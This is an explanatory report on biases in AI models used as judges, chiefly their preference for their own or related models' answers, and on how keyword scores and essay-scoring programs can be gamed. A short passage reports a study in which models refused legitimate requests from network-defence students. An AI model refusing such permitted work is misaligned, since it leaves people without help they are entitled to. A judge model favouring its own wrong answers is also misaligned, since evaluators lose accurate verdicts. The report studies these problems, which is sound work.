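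A surviving self-effect could also come from the judge getting the question wrong. A judge that wrongly picks B on a multiple-choice question will vote for B whoever wrote it, so it will favor its own answer over that of a substitute that chose D. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, the self-effect of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, while that of Qwen2.5 32B stayed at about 12. The judge's own errors may therefore explain part of the effect in Qwen2.5 72B, but they do not explain all of it in either model.

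Some of the results rest on very few cases. The 20-point self-effect of Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from 20 wrong answers, because the model made so few mistakes. The results from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, use hundreds of answers per judge, but the reference verdicts for those answers come from other models.

The control also casts doubt on one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but the benefit is inconsistent with substitutes as a baseline. Step-by-step reasoning cut Llama 3.3 70B's self-effect on MMLU from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's on MATH500 from 9.4 to 18.9.

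Undeserved credit inflates a model's score whether the judge is incompetent or favors its own answers, but the remedies differ. In the worked example, an outside judge that was equally poor at these questions might still give the losing answers a vote of about 0.35. An outside judge would therefore remove only the inflation caused by self-preference, and removing the rest would take a more capable judge.

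### Could guesswork explain the medical rankings?

Random ranking explains little of the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found in medical judges. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own 4.5th on average. The outside judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers 4.7th, so random ranking would have given Sol a bias of about +0.2 places, but its actual bias was +2.94. The outside judges ranked the answers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra above 4.5th on average, so random ranking would have given those two a negative bias. Only the two Qwen judges had answers weak enough for random ranking to account for all of their apparent self-preference.

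Sol could still misjudge answers consistently. It might make a medical error in its own answer and then give higher scores to any answer that repeats the error. To test for this, physicians would need to identify Sol's worse answers so that researchers could replace them with equally poor ones from other models.

### Answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues matched answers that were about equally good, rather than answers that lost. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 instructions, each out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer. It saw every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

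LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of its pairs. For the baseline, the researchers used pairs of other models' answers and designated one answer in each pair as the target. LongCat chose the target both times in 43.4% of cases. Its self-preference is the difference between the two rates, 30.7 percentage points.

Self-preference averaged less than +2 points across the 20 models, so the main finding is how much judges differ. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured the other answer, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the other answer most strongly, at −22.9 points, the opposite extreme from LongCat.

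Some of the judges were too poor for their results to mean much. The researchers also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was far better, and seven of the 20 failed to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking picked it 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than eight points and four favoured others by more than eight. A judge can evidently recognise quality well and still strongly favour either its own answers or those of others.

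The more basic of the measure's two weaknesses is that it relies on two models' scores to determine which outputs are of equal quality, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the method's classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. So in some pairs classified as equal, the judge may have been responding to a real difference in quality.

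The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues meant it to. By their definition, every pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that picked the same answer both times would therefore score exactly 50%, whatever its preferences. The baseline does correct for verdicts that depend on the order of the answers.

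### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues at KAIST removed writing style from the test by having ten models select ready-made story sentences instead of writing their own. Each model made 30 selections. All ten then rated all 300, without being told which model had made each one, on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, while Qwen3.6 35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so much of its preference was probably deserved.

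Across all ten judges, the average self-effect was +0.181 points after the researchers adjusted for strictness and quality. It fell to almost zero only when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring scores. A judge like that can appear to favour itself simply because it gives its usual score to its own selections when the other judges rate them low.

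Because the result depended on excluding two judges, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the self-effect vary between judges. The average was again +0.181, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to +0.44. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the judges share a self-preference, but it does not rule out self-preference in individual judges.

For the label experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's that the judge had rated almost equally when blind. They then showed the judge each selection under both labels, "own" and "other". Judges scored selections about 0.4 points higher when they were labelled "own", partly because that label raised scores above the blind ratings and partly because "other" lowered them. Six of the ten judges showed both effects, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores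 for "own" and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

True authorship made almost no difference in this experiment. However, the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind ratings, which would already have included any preference for its own outputs, so the result is not further evidence against blind self-preference.

### Why the medical judges behaved differently

The medical judges, by contrast, favoured their own answers when blind, and model names hardly affected them. The blind results most likely differ because the selections contained no prose. The selections did differ by model, and a simple classifier identified the right one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but those differences were not enough to produce a clear preference. Full answers add wording, layout and length, and Ansari and colleagues also suspect that such features drive the effect.

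When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same humorous style, the DBG score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4 points to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for part of that judge's preference, but most of it remained after the rewriting.

Ranking may also have magnified a small preference. In the medical study, the models that the judges placed second to sixth overall had average rubric totals within 1.24 points of each other, out of 25. An extra quarter of a point on each of the five criteria could lift an answer from sixth to second. The KAIST analysis with all ten judges had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so it could have missed an increase of that size. But ranking cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in the medical conversations also gave their own work higher rubric scores, by 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations after the researchers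 put all the judges on a common scale.

The missing prose does not explain why the labels had such different effects, because labels still shifted the scores when Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 written research proposals. More likely reasons are the more explicit wording of "your own" and the difference between rating one item and ranking eight. Neither team tested the other's labels, so the two are hard to separate.

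In the proposal experiment, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label seems to change what the judge expects of a proposal. When a model reviews and revises its own draft, telling it that the draft is its own may therefore be enough to shift its verdict, even if it shows no self-preference when authorship is hidden.

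## What in an unlabelled answer sways the judge?

An answer's style, length, content and position can still influence a judge after the author's name is removed. Some of these cues are tied to the author, but even those that aren't, such as position, can decide the verdict.

### Recognising its own writing

Judges may prefer their own answers because they recognise them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this idea on news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and humans, covering 2,000 articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one from another source and asked which was better and, in a separate prompt, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those of the two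 GPT models.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the finished models further, using examples from 500 articles. The correct response was always to pick the model's own summary. After this training, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries when asked about quality. The researchers also fine-tuned copies on unrelated properties, such as length and vowel count, and the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference held for those copies.

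Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this shows recognition and preference rise and fall together, but not that one causes the other. They checked whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries, and found that the models slightly preferred those written beforehand. But the recognition and preference prompts both asked for a choice between the same two summaries, so training a model to pick its own in response to one prompt could have taught it to do the same in response to the other.

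A model might also use a single impression of quality to decide both which summary is better and which is its own. Llama 2's behaviour before fine-tuning fits this explanation. On one of the two sets of articles, its confidence that a summary was its own had a correlation of 0.73 with its confidence that the summary was better. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.41, although GPT-3.5 was better than Llama 2 at recognising its own work.

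Newer evidence supports a link between recognition and preference. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, judges wrongly passed their own failed tests 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models when they recognised the program as theirs, and the ratio was lower when they did not. But judges don't seem to need to recognise their own outputs to favour them. *The Unreliable Judges*, a comparison of six language models with 71 human experts, found strong self-preference in the models even though they could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a response.

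### Familiar text

A judge that favours any familiar text could favour its own writing without recognising it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word of a text. If a model gave every word a probability of one in ten, for example, the text's perplexity would be 10. A model mostly chooses words to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

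Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied eight judges using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Some of it may not be bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and in the rest the two answers were probably closer in quality, which would make any judge agree with people less often.

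The researchers then compared verdicts with perplexity for the six open models in the group. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most of the six chose their own answer about as often as another model's, which suggested that they were responding to familiarity rather than authorship. Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) separately found that models judging summaries also preferred low-perplexity text.

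Later studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, where self-preference should have vanished if perplexity fully explained it. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but on HealthBench it was 1.03, which is barely a preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preferences, so perplexity accounted for at most about 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one.

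Chae and colleagues also doubt that familiarity is enough to explain a judge's preferences. A judge's own story selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet the blind test showed no clear preference for them. Familiarity also cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical text. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the sentences were ready-made and may have differed little in perplexity.

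### Answers learned from the judge

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often use a large model to write answers, train a smaller model (the student) on them, and then have the large model judge the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this bias preference leakage.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. All the copies started from versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that they would not already have habits from another chatbot. The trained copies then answered questions from the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged these answers in pairs.

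The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers beats the student trained on Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but in 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 20% above that (60 ÷ 50 = 1.2). The same calculation for the other student also gives 20%, so the score, which is the average of the two, is 20%.

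The score was 23.6% for Mistral student models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Judge's relationship to the source of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge (same prompts) | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
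| Source had itself learned from the judge (different prompts) | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that a judge's influence can survive two rounds of training. When the researchers trained a second student on the first student's answers, the original teacher favoured the second almost as much as the first. They also diluted the training data with answers from people or various other models. The score fell in proportion to the dilution, with no clear threshold below which the data was safe.

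The leakage score was 16.4% or higher whenever Gemini was one of the two teachers, but between −0.1% and 1.7% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. The effect may depend on how differently the two teachers write and judge. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it shows that each judge favours its own students more than the other judge does, but not which judge is right.

The judges' ability to recognize their students' answers does not explain this bias well. When the researchers asked the judges to identify those answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, around or below chance. But a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the students' teachers.

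Some of those traces were stylistic. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For students of GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For students of Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%.

### Can rewriting hide the author?

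If style reveals who wrote an answer, an evaluator could try to hide this by rewriting the answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, then judged its own response against another model's. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one response was correct, and focused on those where the judge's own response was wrong. In these pairs, judges that recognised a response as their own were also more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63.

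The researchers then had a separate model replace just two words of the judge's reason with synonyms. This made all five main judges less likely to choose their own wrong responses. The table gives figures for four other judges. Accuracy is the share of these cases in which the judge chose the other model's correct response, and recognition is how often it identified its own responses overall.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, two words changed | Recognition, original | Recognition, two words changed |
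|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Thirty human annotators compared 500 responses with their edited versions and found no difference in quality, so the synonyms don't seem to have had this effect by making the responses worse. The edits also changed the judges' verdicts much less when the edited response was another model's. This is good evidence that the judges were reacting to something specific to their own wording. It is less clear whether they recognised the responses as their own, since Mistral Small improved the most but rarely recognised its own responses even before the edits.

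The effect was also small. Three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong response about two thirds of the time. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, but DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest bias of the five main judges, became 2.8 percentage points less accurate overall because it also rejected more of its own correct responses.

Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce the bias further by having each judge paraphrase the competing response, so that both responses were in the judge's own style. Instead, the judges recognised their own responses more often and chose their own wrong ones more often. The researchers' explanation is that, without a difference in style, the judges picked the response they agreed with and guessed that it was their own.

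Paraphrasing an answer can hide its author's style but not the author's opinions. Hiding the opinions too would remove what the judge is supposed to assess. A judge should also be free to prefer answers it believes are correct, since that is how it gets verdicts right.

The choice of paraphraser matters too. If the judge itself paraphrases the answers, they all become familiar to it, while a third model at least gives no contestant's style an obvious advantage. Even then, the benefit is uncertain. Li, Sun and colleagues tested paraphrasing on comparisons that people had already judged, each including one answer from a student of GPT-4. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4's rate of wrongly favouring the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. After paraphrasing, the gap was 18.7 points.

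### Position, length and formatting

Judges also respond to cues that favour no particular author, such as the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured how often their judges chose the first answer on MT-Bench. The rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so two models from one company can differ greatly.

A judge that favours neither position overall can still change its verdict when the order of the answers changes. The same researchers tested 16 judges for this, and the median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's reversal rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a smaller share of their verdicts on the harder questions. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply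 to judges that reason before answering.

Position effects can be larger on specialist texts. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Swapping the order reversed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second. The researchers interpret the direction of these reversals as a bias towards model-written summaries, but a judge that favoured whichever summary came first would produce the same pattern.

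The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts on MT-Bench, with correlations of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. They warn that this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring length. The comparison also did not hold quality fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) came closer to holding it fixed by padding answers with filler. Llama and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude tended to prefer the unpadded ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When one answer had instead been cut short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

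The most worrying result comes from *The Unreliable Judges*, which shuffled responses so that each was paired with the wrong question. Long responses kept their high scores, but short ones did not. A long response may happen to cover part of another question, so it might deserve some credit, but not a score close to its original one. The models' scores also correlated with length and variety of vocabulary, while the human experts' scores did not. The researchers then altered a judge's internal activity and found that verbosity was a major cause of its bias, including its self-preference. This helps explain how judges could favour responses without being able to identify who wrote them.

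The judges in the medical ranking study also strongly favoured long answers, so length can matter elsewhere despite the near-zero correlations on MT-Bench. Its effect varies with the judge and the task. On short exam answers, *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found a clear length bias in GPT-4's grading only among answers above the median of 277 characters.

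Formatting can sway a judge more than position or length. In *Judging the Judges*, the largest bias came from markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Better models do not reliably avoid such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when Anthropic released it in 2025, was highly susceptible to several.

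### What the remedies remove

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a judge's overall bias towards one position. A judge that always picks the first answer will then give each answer one win, which is fair but doesn't show which answer is better. Swapping doesn't remove the influence of cues in the text itself, because they move with the answer. Mahbub and Feng discarded every verdict that changed with the order, and the judges still favoured their own wrong responses.

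Swapping the order of the answers can also lower a judge's accuracy. On deliberately misleading pairs from LLMBar, *Judging the Judges* found that swapping lowered accuracy by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. This may be because a judge that picks the right answer in only one order no longer counts as correct. If so, the lower figure is the better measure, because it excludes successes that depended on the order.

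Telling a judge to ignore length is the simplest way to control for it, but this made almost no difference to GPT-4 in the exam study. A two-step prompt halved the length bias. GPT-4 first checked whether each point in the sample solution appeared in the student's answer, then counted the points, so repetition could not earn extra marks. AlpacaEval 2.0 instead adjusts the scores statistically. Any such adjustment risks penalising answers that are longer because they are more complete, and it doesn't remove preferences unrelated to length. Preference leakage on AlpacaEval 2.0 was still 18.4% when the judge had taught the student model.

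Using a judge from an unrelated family removes the judge's preference for its own answers and most of its preference for answers from related models. It does not remove biases that all judges share, such as favouring long answers, and panels in the study by Pombal and colleagues showed that unrelated judges can make the same mistakes. It is also hard to tell which models are unrelated, because most developers do not disclose their training data and one company's model may have been trained on another's outputs. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, regardless of developer. Evaluators should avoid using GPT-4o to judge a model they know was trained on its outputs, but people outside the company often don't have that information.

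Statistical correction adjusts the judge's scores afterwards without changing its verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues estimated GPT-4's bias on a separate set of examples and corrected for it, which cut the 17.8-point gap in its errors to 7.3 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step cut the gap only to 15.6.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected judges' ratings without using human verdicts. They had ten models judge one another's answers and used the verdicts to compute Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict counted, partly according to how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. They trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. On 100 new prompts, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and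 56% higher than the other judges did before the correction, and between 15% lower and 4% higher after it. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The improved correlation matters more than the narrower range, because the training would have made the judges agree more whether or not they became more accurate. The method works when judges have different biases that partly cancel out. A judge that was already accurate may get slightly worse, because the correction pulls it towards less accurate judges. If most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the average will also have it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction could then reinforce it.

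## Why can a keyword score not tell engagement from mention?

An evaluator could avoid self-preference by replacing the language model judge with a program that looks for particular words. The program would apply the same rule to every author, cost almost nothing to run and return the same result every time, but it could not distinguish an answer that uses an idea from one that only names it.

A keyword score is any score that depends only on which listed words or phrases appear in an answer. A common version is coverage, the fraction of listed keywords that appear in the answer. Mastra's *Keyword coverage scorer*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, takes its list from the input text. It drops common words such as "the" and "and", ignores capitalization, matches different forms of the same word and keeps technical terms such as "machine learning" together.

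One of Mastra's sample inputs is "JavaScript frameworks like React and Vue". The answer "React and Vue are nothing like JavaScript frameworks" contains every keyword, so under this formula it scores 1 even though it contradicts the input.

A keyword score depends only on which listed words appear in an answer. Two answers that contain the same listed words therefore get the same score, even if one engages with an idea and the other only mentions it. This is true of any list, so a better one would not solve the problem, and neither would changing the words' weights or the pass mark.

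### Four answers to one question

Suppose a patient has agreed to have her gallbladder removed. Her surgeon wants to remove her healthy appendix during the same operation, without asking her, in case it causes trouble later. Should the surgeon do this? A good answer applies informed consent, the principle that patients must understand and agree to a procedure beforehand. The keyword score checks for the phrase "informed consent".

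| Answer | Contains the phrase? | Engages with the idea? |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Informed consent to one procedure does not cover another. The surgeon should explain the risks and ask her first." | Yes | Yes |
| "This case raises issues of informed consent, safety and cost. The surgeon should go ahead, as it may prevent a second operation." | Yes | No |
| "Informed consent is a formality here. The surgeon knows best and should go ahead." | Yes | No |
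| "No. She agreed to lose her gallbladder, not her appendix. The surgeon should tell her what the extra surgery involves and let her decide." | No | Yes |

Two of the three answers credited by the keyword score are false positives, since both would let the surgeon operate without the patient's agreement. The score also misses the last answer, which applies the principle without naming it.

An answer can engage with a consideration and still set it aside. If the patient were unconscious and would die without surgery, "informed consent is impossible here, so the surgeon should go ahead" would apply the principle soundly. This answer has the same keyword and recommendation as the answer that calls consent a formality. The facts of the case make it right, but the word list does not include those facts.

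### What a hit rate says about engagement

Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, and 300 of them engage with informed consent. The phrase "informed consent" appears in 95% of those 300 and in 60% of the other 700. A keyword score counts 285 + 420 = 705 answers, but only 285 of them (40%) engage with the concept. The resulting score of 70.5% is more than twice the true engagement rate of 30%.

In this example, the keyword score is more reliable when the phrase is absent than when it is present. Only 15 of the 295 answers without the phrase (5%) engage with the idea, so an evaluator could ask people to read only the 705 answers that contain it and miss few that engage.

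Comparing two systems can go wrong more badly, because the score may put them in the wrong order:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that engage | 40% | 20% |
| Engaged answers with the keyword | 95% | 95% |
| Other answers with the keyword | 30% | 80% |
| Overall hit rate | 56% | 83% |

A engages twice as often as B, but B has a much higher keyword score. Most of B's score (64 of its 83 percentage points) comes from answers that mention the phrase without engaging with it.

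The ranking would have been correct if both systems had mentioned the phrase equally often in their other answers. If each had mentioned it in 60% of them, A's hit rate would have been 74% and B's 67%. But we have little reason to expect equal rates. A system that opens every answer with a list of relevant considerations will mention far more of them than a terse system, whether or not it uses them.

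An evaluator who knew these rates could correct for them. If H is the overall hit rate, h the rate among engaged answers and m the rate among the others, the share of answers that engage is (H − m) ÷ (h − m). For A, this gives the correct share, (0.56 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40. To estimate m, however, someone has to read a sample of each system's answers and decide which ones engage, and the keyword score was supposed to save that work. When m is high, small errors in the hit rate also change the estimate a lot. If B's measured hit rate were 85% instead of 83%, its estimated engagement would rise from 20% to 33%.

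### Better lists and better matching

Adding synonyms and related phrases to the keyword list can make a hit weaker evidence of engagement. The phrase "let her decide" would catch the answer that applies consent without naming it, but a longer list also gives answers that don't engage more ways to score. Suppose the additions raise the hit rate from 95% to 99% among engaged answers and from 60% to 75% among the rest. The share of hits that come from engaged answers then falls from 40% to 36%.

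A long keyword list can also match almost every answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) applied several bias measures to language models' answers about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One measure was HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words in 17 categories. Even with its most troublesome entry removed, HurtLex flagged 85% to 90% of the answers that weren't refusals, because it included words such as "political" and "disorder", which is hard to avoid in an answer about mental illness.

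HurtLex flagged every response that said "I can't assist with that request", because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was a HurtLex entry. On one of the two datasets, this made responses about North Koreans score 1.18 times as high as responses about Americans. Removing "can" reversed the comparison, lowering the ratio to 0.77.

Rules for negation would catch a dismissal such as "informed consent is not needed". But "the surgeon may not skip informed consent" also contains "not", and it supports the principle. "Informed consent is a formality here" dismisses the principle without a negative word, and an answer that only lists consent among the issues has none either. Handling all such cases would require working out what each answer claims, which is no longer keyword scoring.

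Embedding similarity is more promising. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings have similar numbers. An evaluator can measure how close an answer is to a reference answer, even if they share few words. This would probably recognise the answer that never uses the phrase. It would be less useful against the one that calls consent a formality, because that answer covers the same subject as a good one. Dev and colleagues include semantic similarity among the automatic measures that can miss specialist meaning in open-ended tasks, and point out that these measures produce grades without explanations.

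*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in how models refuse requests. It covers 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition, so every request was legitimate. Embeddings of the requests predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether a request contained attack-related words or claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, at 0.57. The paper concludes that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, whatever their purpose. This is an inference, because the study had no attackers' requests for comparison, but it fits the general point that similarity captures a text's subject better than its purpose.

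### Proxies in essay scoring

The best defence of keyword scores is that in ordinary writing the right words tend to accompany good work. Automated essay scoring has relied on this correlation since the 1960s, when Ellis Page developed the first system. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) quotes Page's 1966 distinction between a "trin", the intrinsic quality to be judged, and a "prox", a measurable stand-in for it. For example, a computer that could not tell whether a student had chosen words aptly could instead count how many of them were not on a list of common words.

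Proxies worked well on ordinary essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study of e-rater, the scoring program of the US testing organisation ETS. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote essays for the GRE, an admissions test. The essays were marked from 1 to 6, and e-rater's score was within one point of a human rater's for 93% of them. Two human raters were within one point of each other for 99%.

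In *Stumping E-Rater*, the same researchers (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) then invited writing experts and others to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. They told the writers how the program worked, including which cue words it searched for. Twenty-seven people submitted 63 essays, which two trained readers also marked without knowing what each writer had intended.

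E-rater came within one point of the readers on only about 65% of these essays, while the readers came within one point of each other on 92%. The correlation between the two readers' scores was 0.82, but e-rater's correlations with them were 0.42 and 0.37. Of the 30 essays designed to score too high, 26 did. Six of those gained only half a point, but eight gained two points or more. Writers who aimed for an undeservedly low score succeeded in only 10 of 24 attempts.

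Repeating whole paragraphs was one of the most effective tricks. Others relied on relevant content words, which some writers included while using faulty logic or missing the point. According to NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring from a US association of English teachers, some essays with top machine scores and very low human scores used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it. These essays mentioned the argument without analysing it, as the task required.

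ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic essays. It also limited e-rater's role in the GRE, and by 2014 used it there only to check human scores. If e-rater and the first human rater disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came only from the human raters.

In 2014 Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program that turns one to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. One sentence it produced was "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's online practice service for the GRE. All scored at least 4, and 16 received the top score of 6.

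Keywords only partly explained the high scores. E-rater also measured grammar, structure and length, and 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. These results show that a meaningless essay could score well on vocabulary and these other measures together, but not how much the vocabulary alone raised the scores.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that the detector ETS built in response separated the nonsense from genuine essays with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human experts had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. A more general measure, how closely an essay's words relate to one another, only partly separated the two groups.

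Perelman objects that the detector solves the wrong problem, since students can't run the generator in an exam but can memorise long words and pad their essays. Small changes of this kind may not raise scores much. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left between 80% and 90% of the scores unchanged. But Perelman points out that the updated e-rater still gave the nonsense essays moderate to high scores, so the detector had identified them without changing which features earned a high score.

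### Why the correlation weakens

Perelman compares a proxy to a wall of books. Someone with a large library is probably well read, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot. The books stop being good evidence of reading once people buy them to look well read.

The same thing happens to a keyword when writers learn that it earns credit. Writers can mention informed consent without understanding it, so the easiest way to raise the score is to add the phrase to answers that don't use the idea. In the table below, 30% of answers engage with the idea, and 95% of those contain the phrase. Only the share of the other answers that contain the phrase varies.

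| Other answers with the phrase | Overall hit rate | Hits that engage | Correlation between phrase and engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.5% | 67% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 70.5% | 40% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 31% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 30% | 0 |

The hit rate more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although no answer improves. In the bottom row, the phrase carries no information about engagement. The correlation of 0.70, if measured before the writers knew about the keyword, would be badly misleading afterwards.

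Coaching may have had this effect on real exams. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested as one possible reason that students at coaching schools memorise long passages, which the program would score as well written but a person would find slightly off topic. Their other explanations included that e-rater penalised grammatical errors too lightly and gave too much credit for length.

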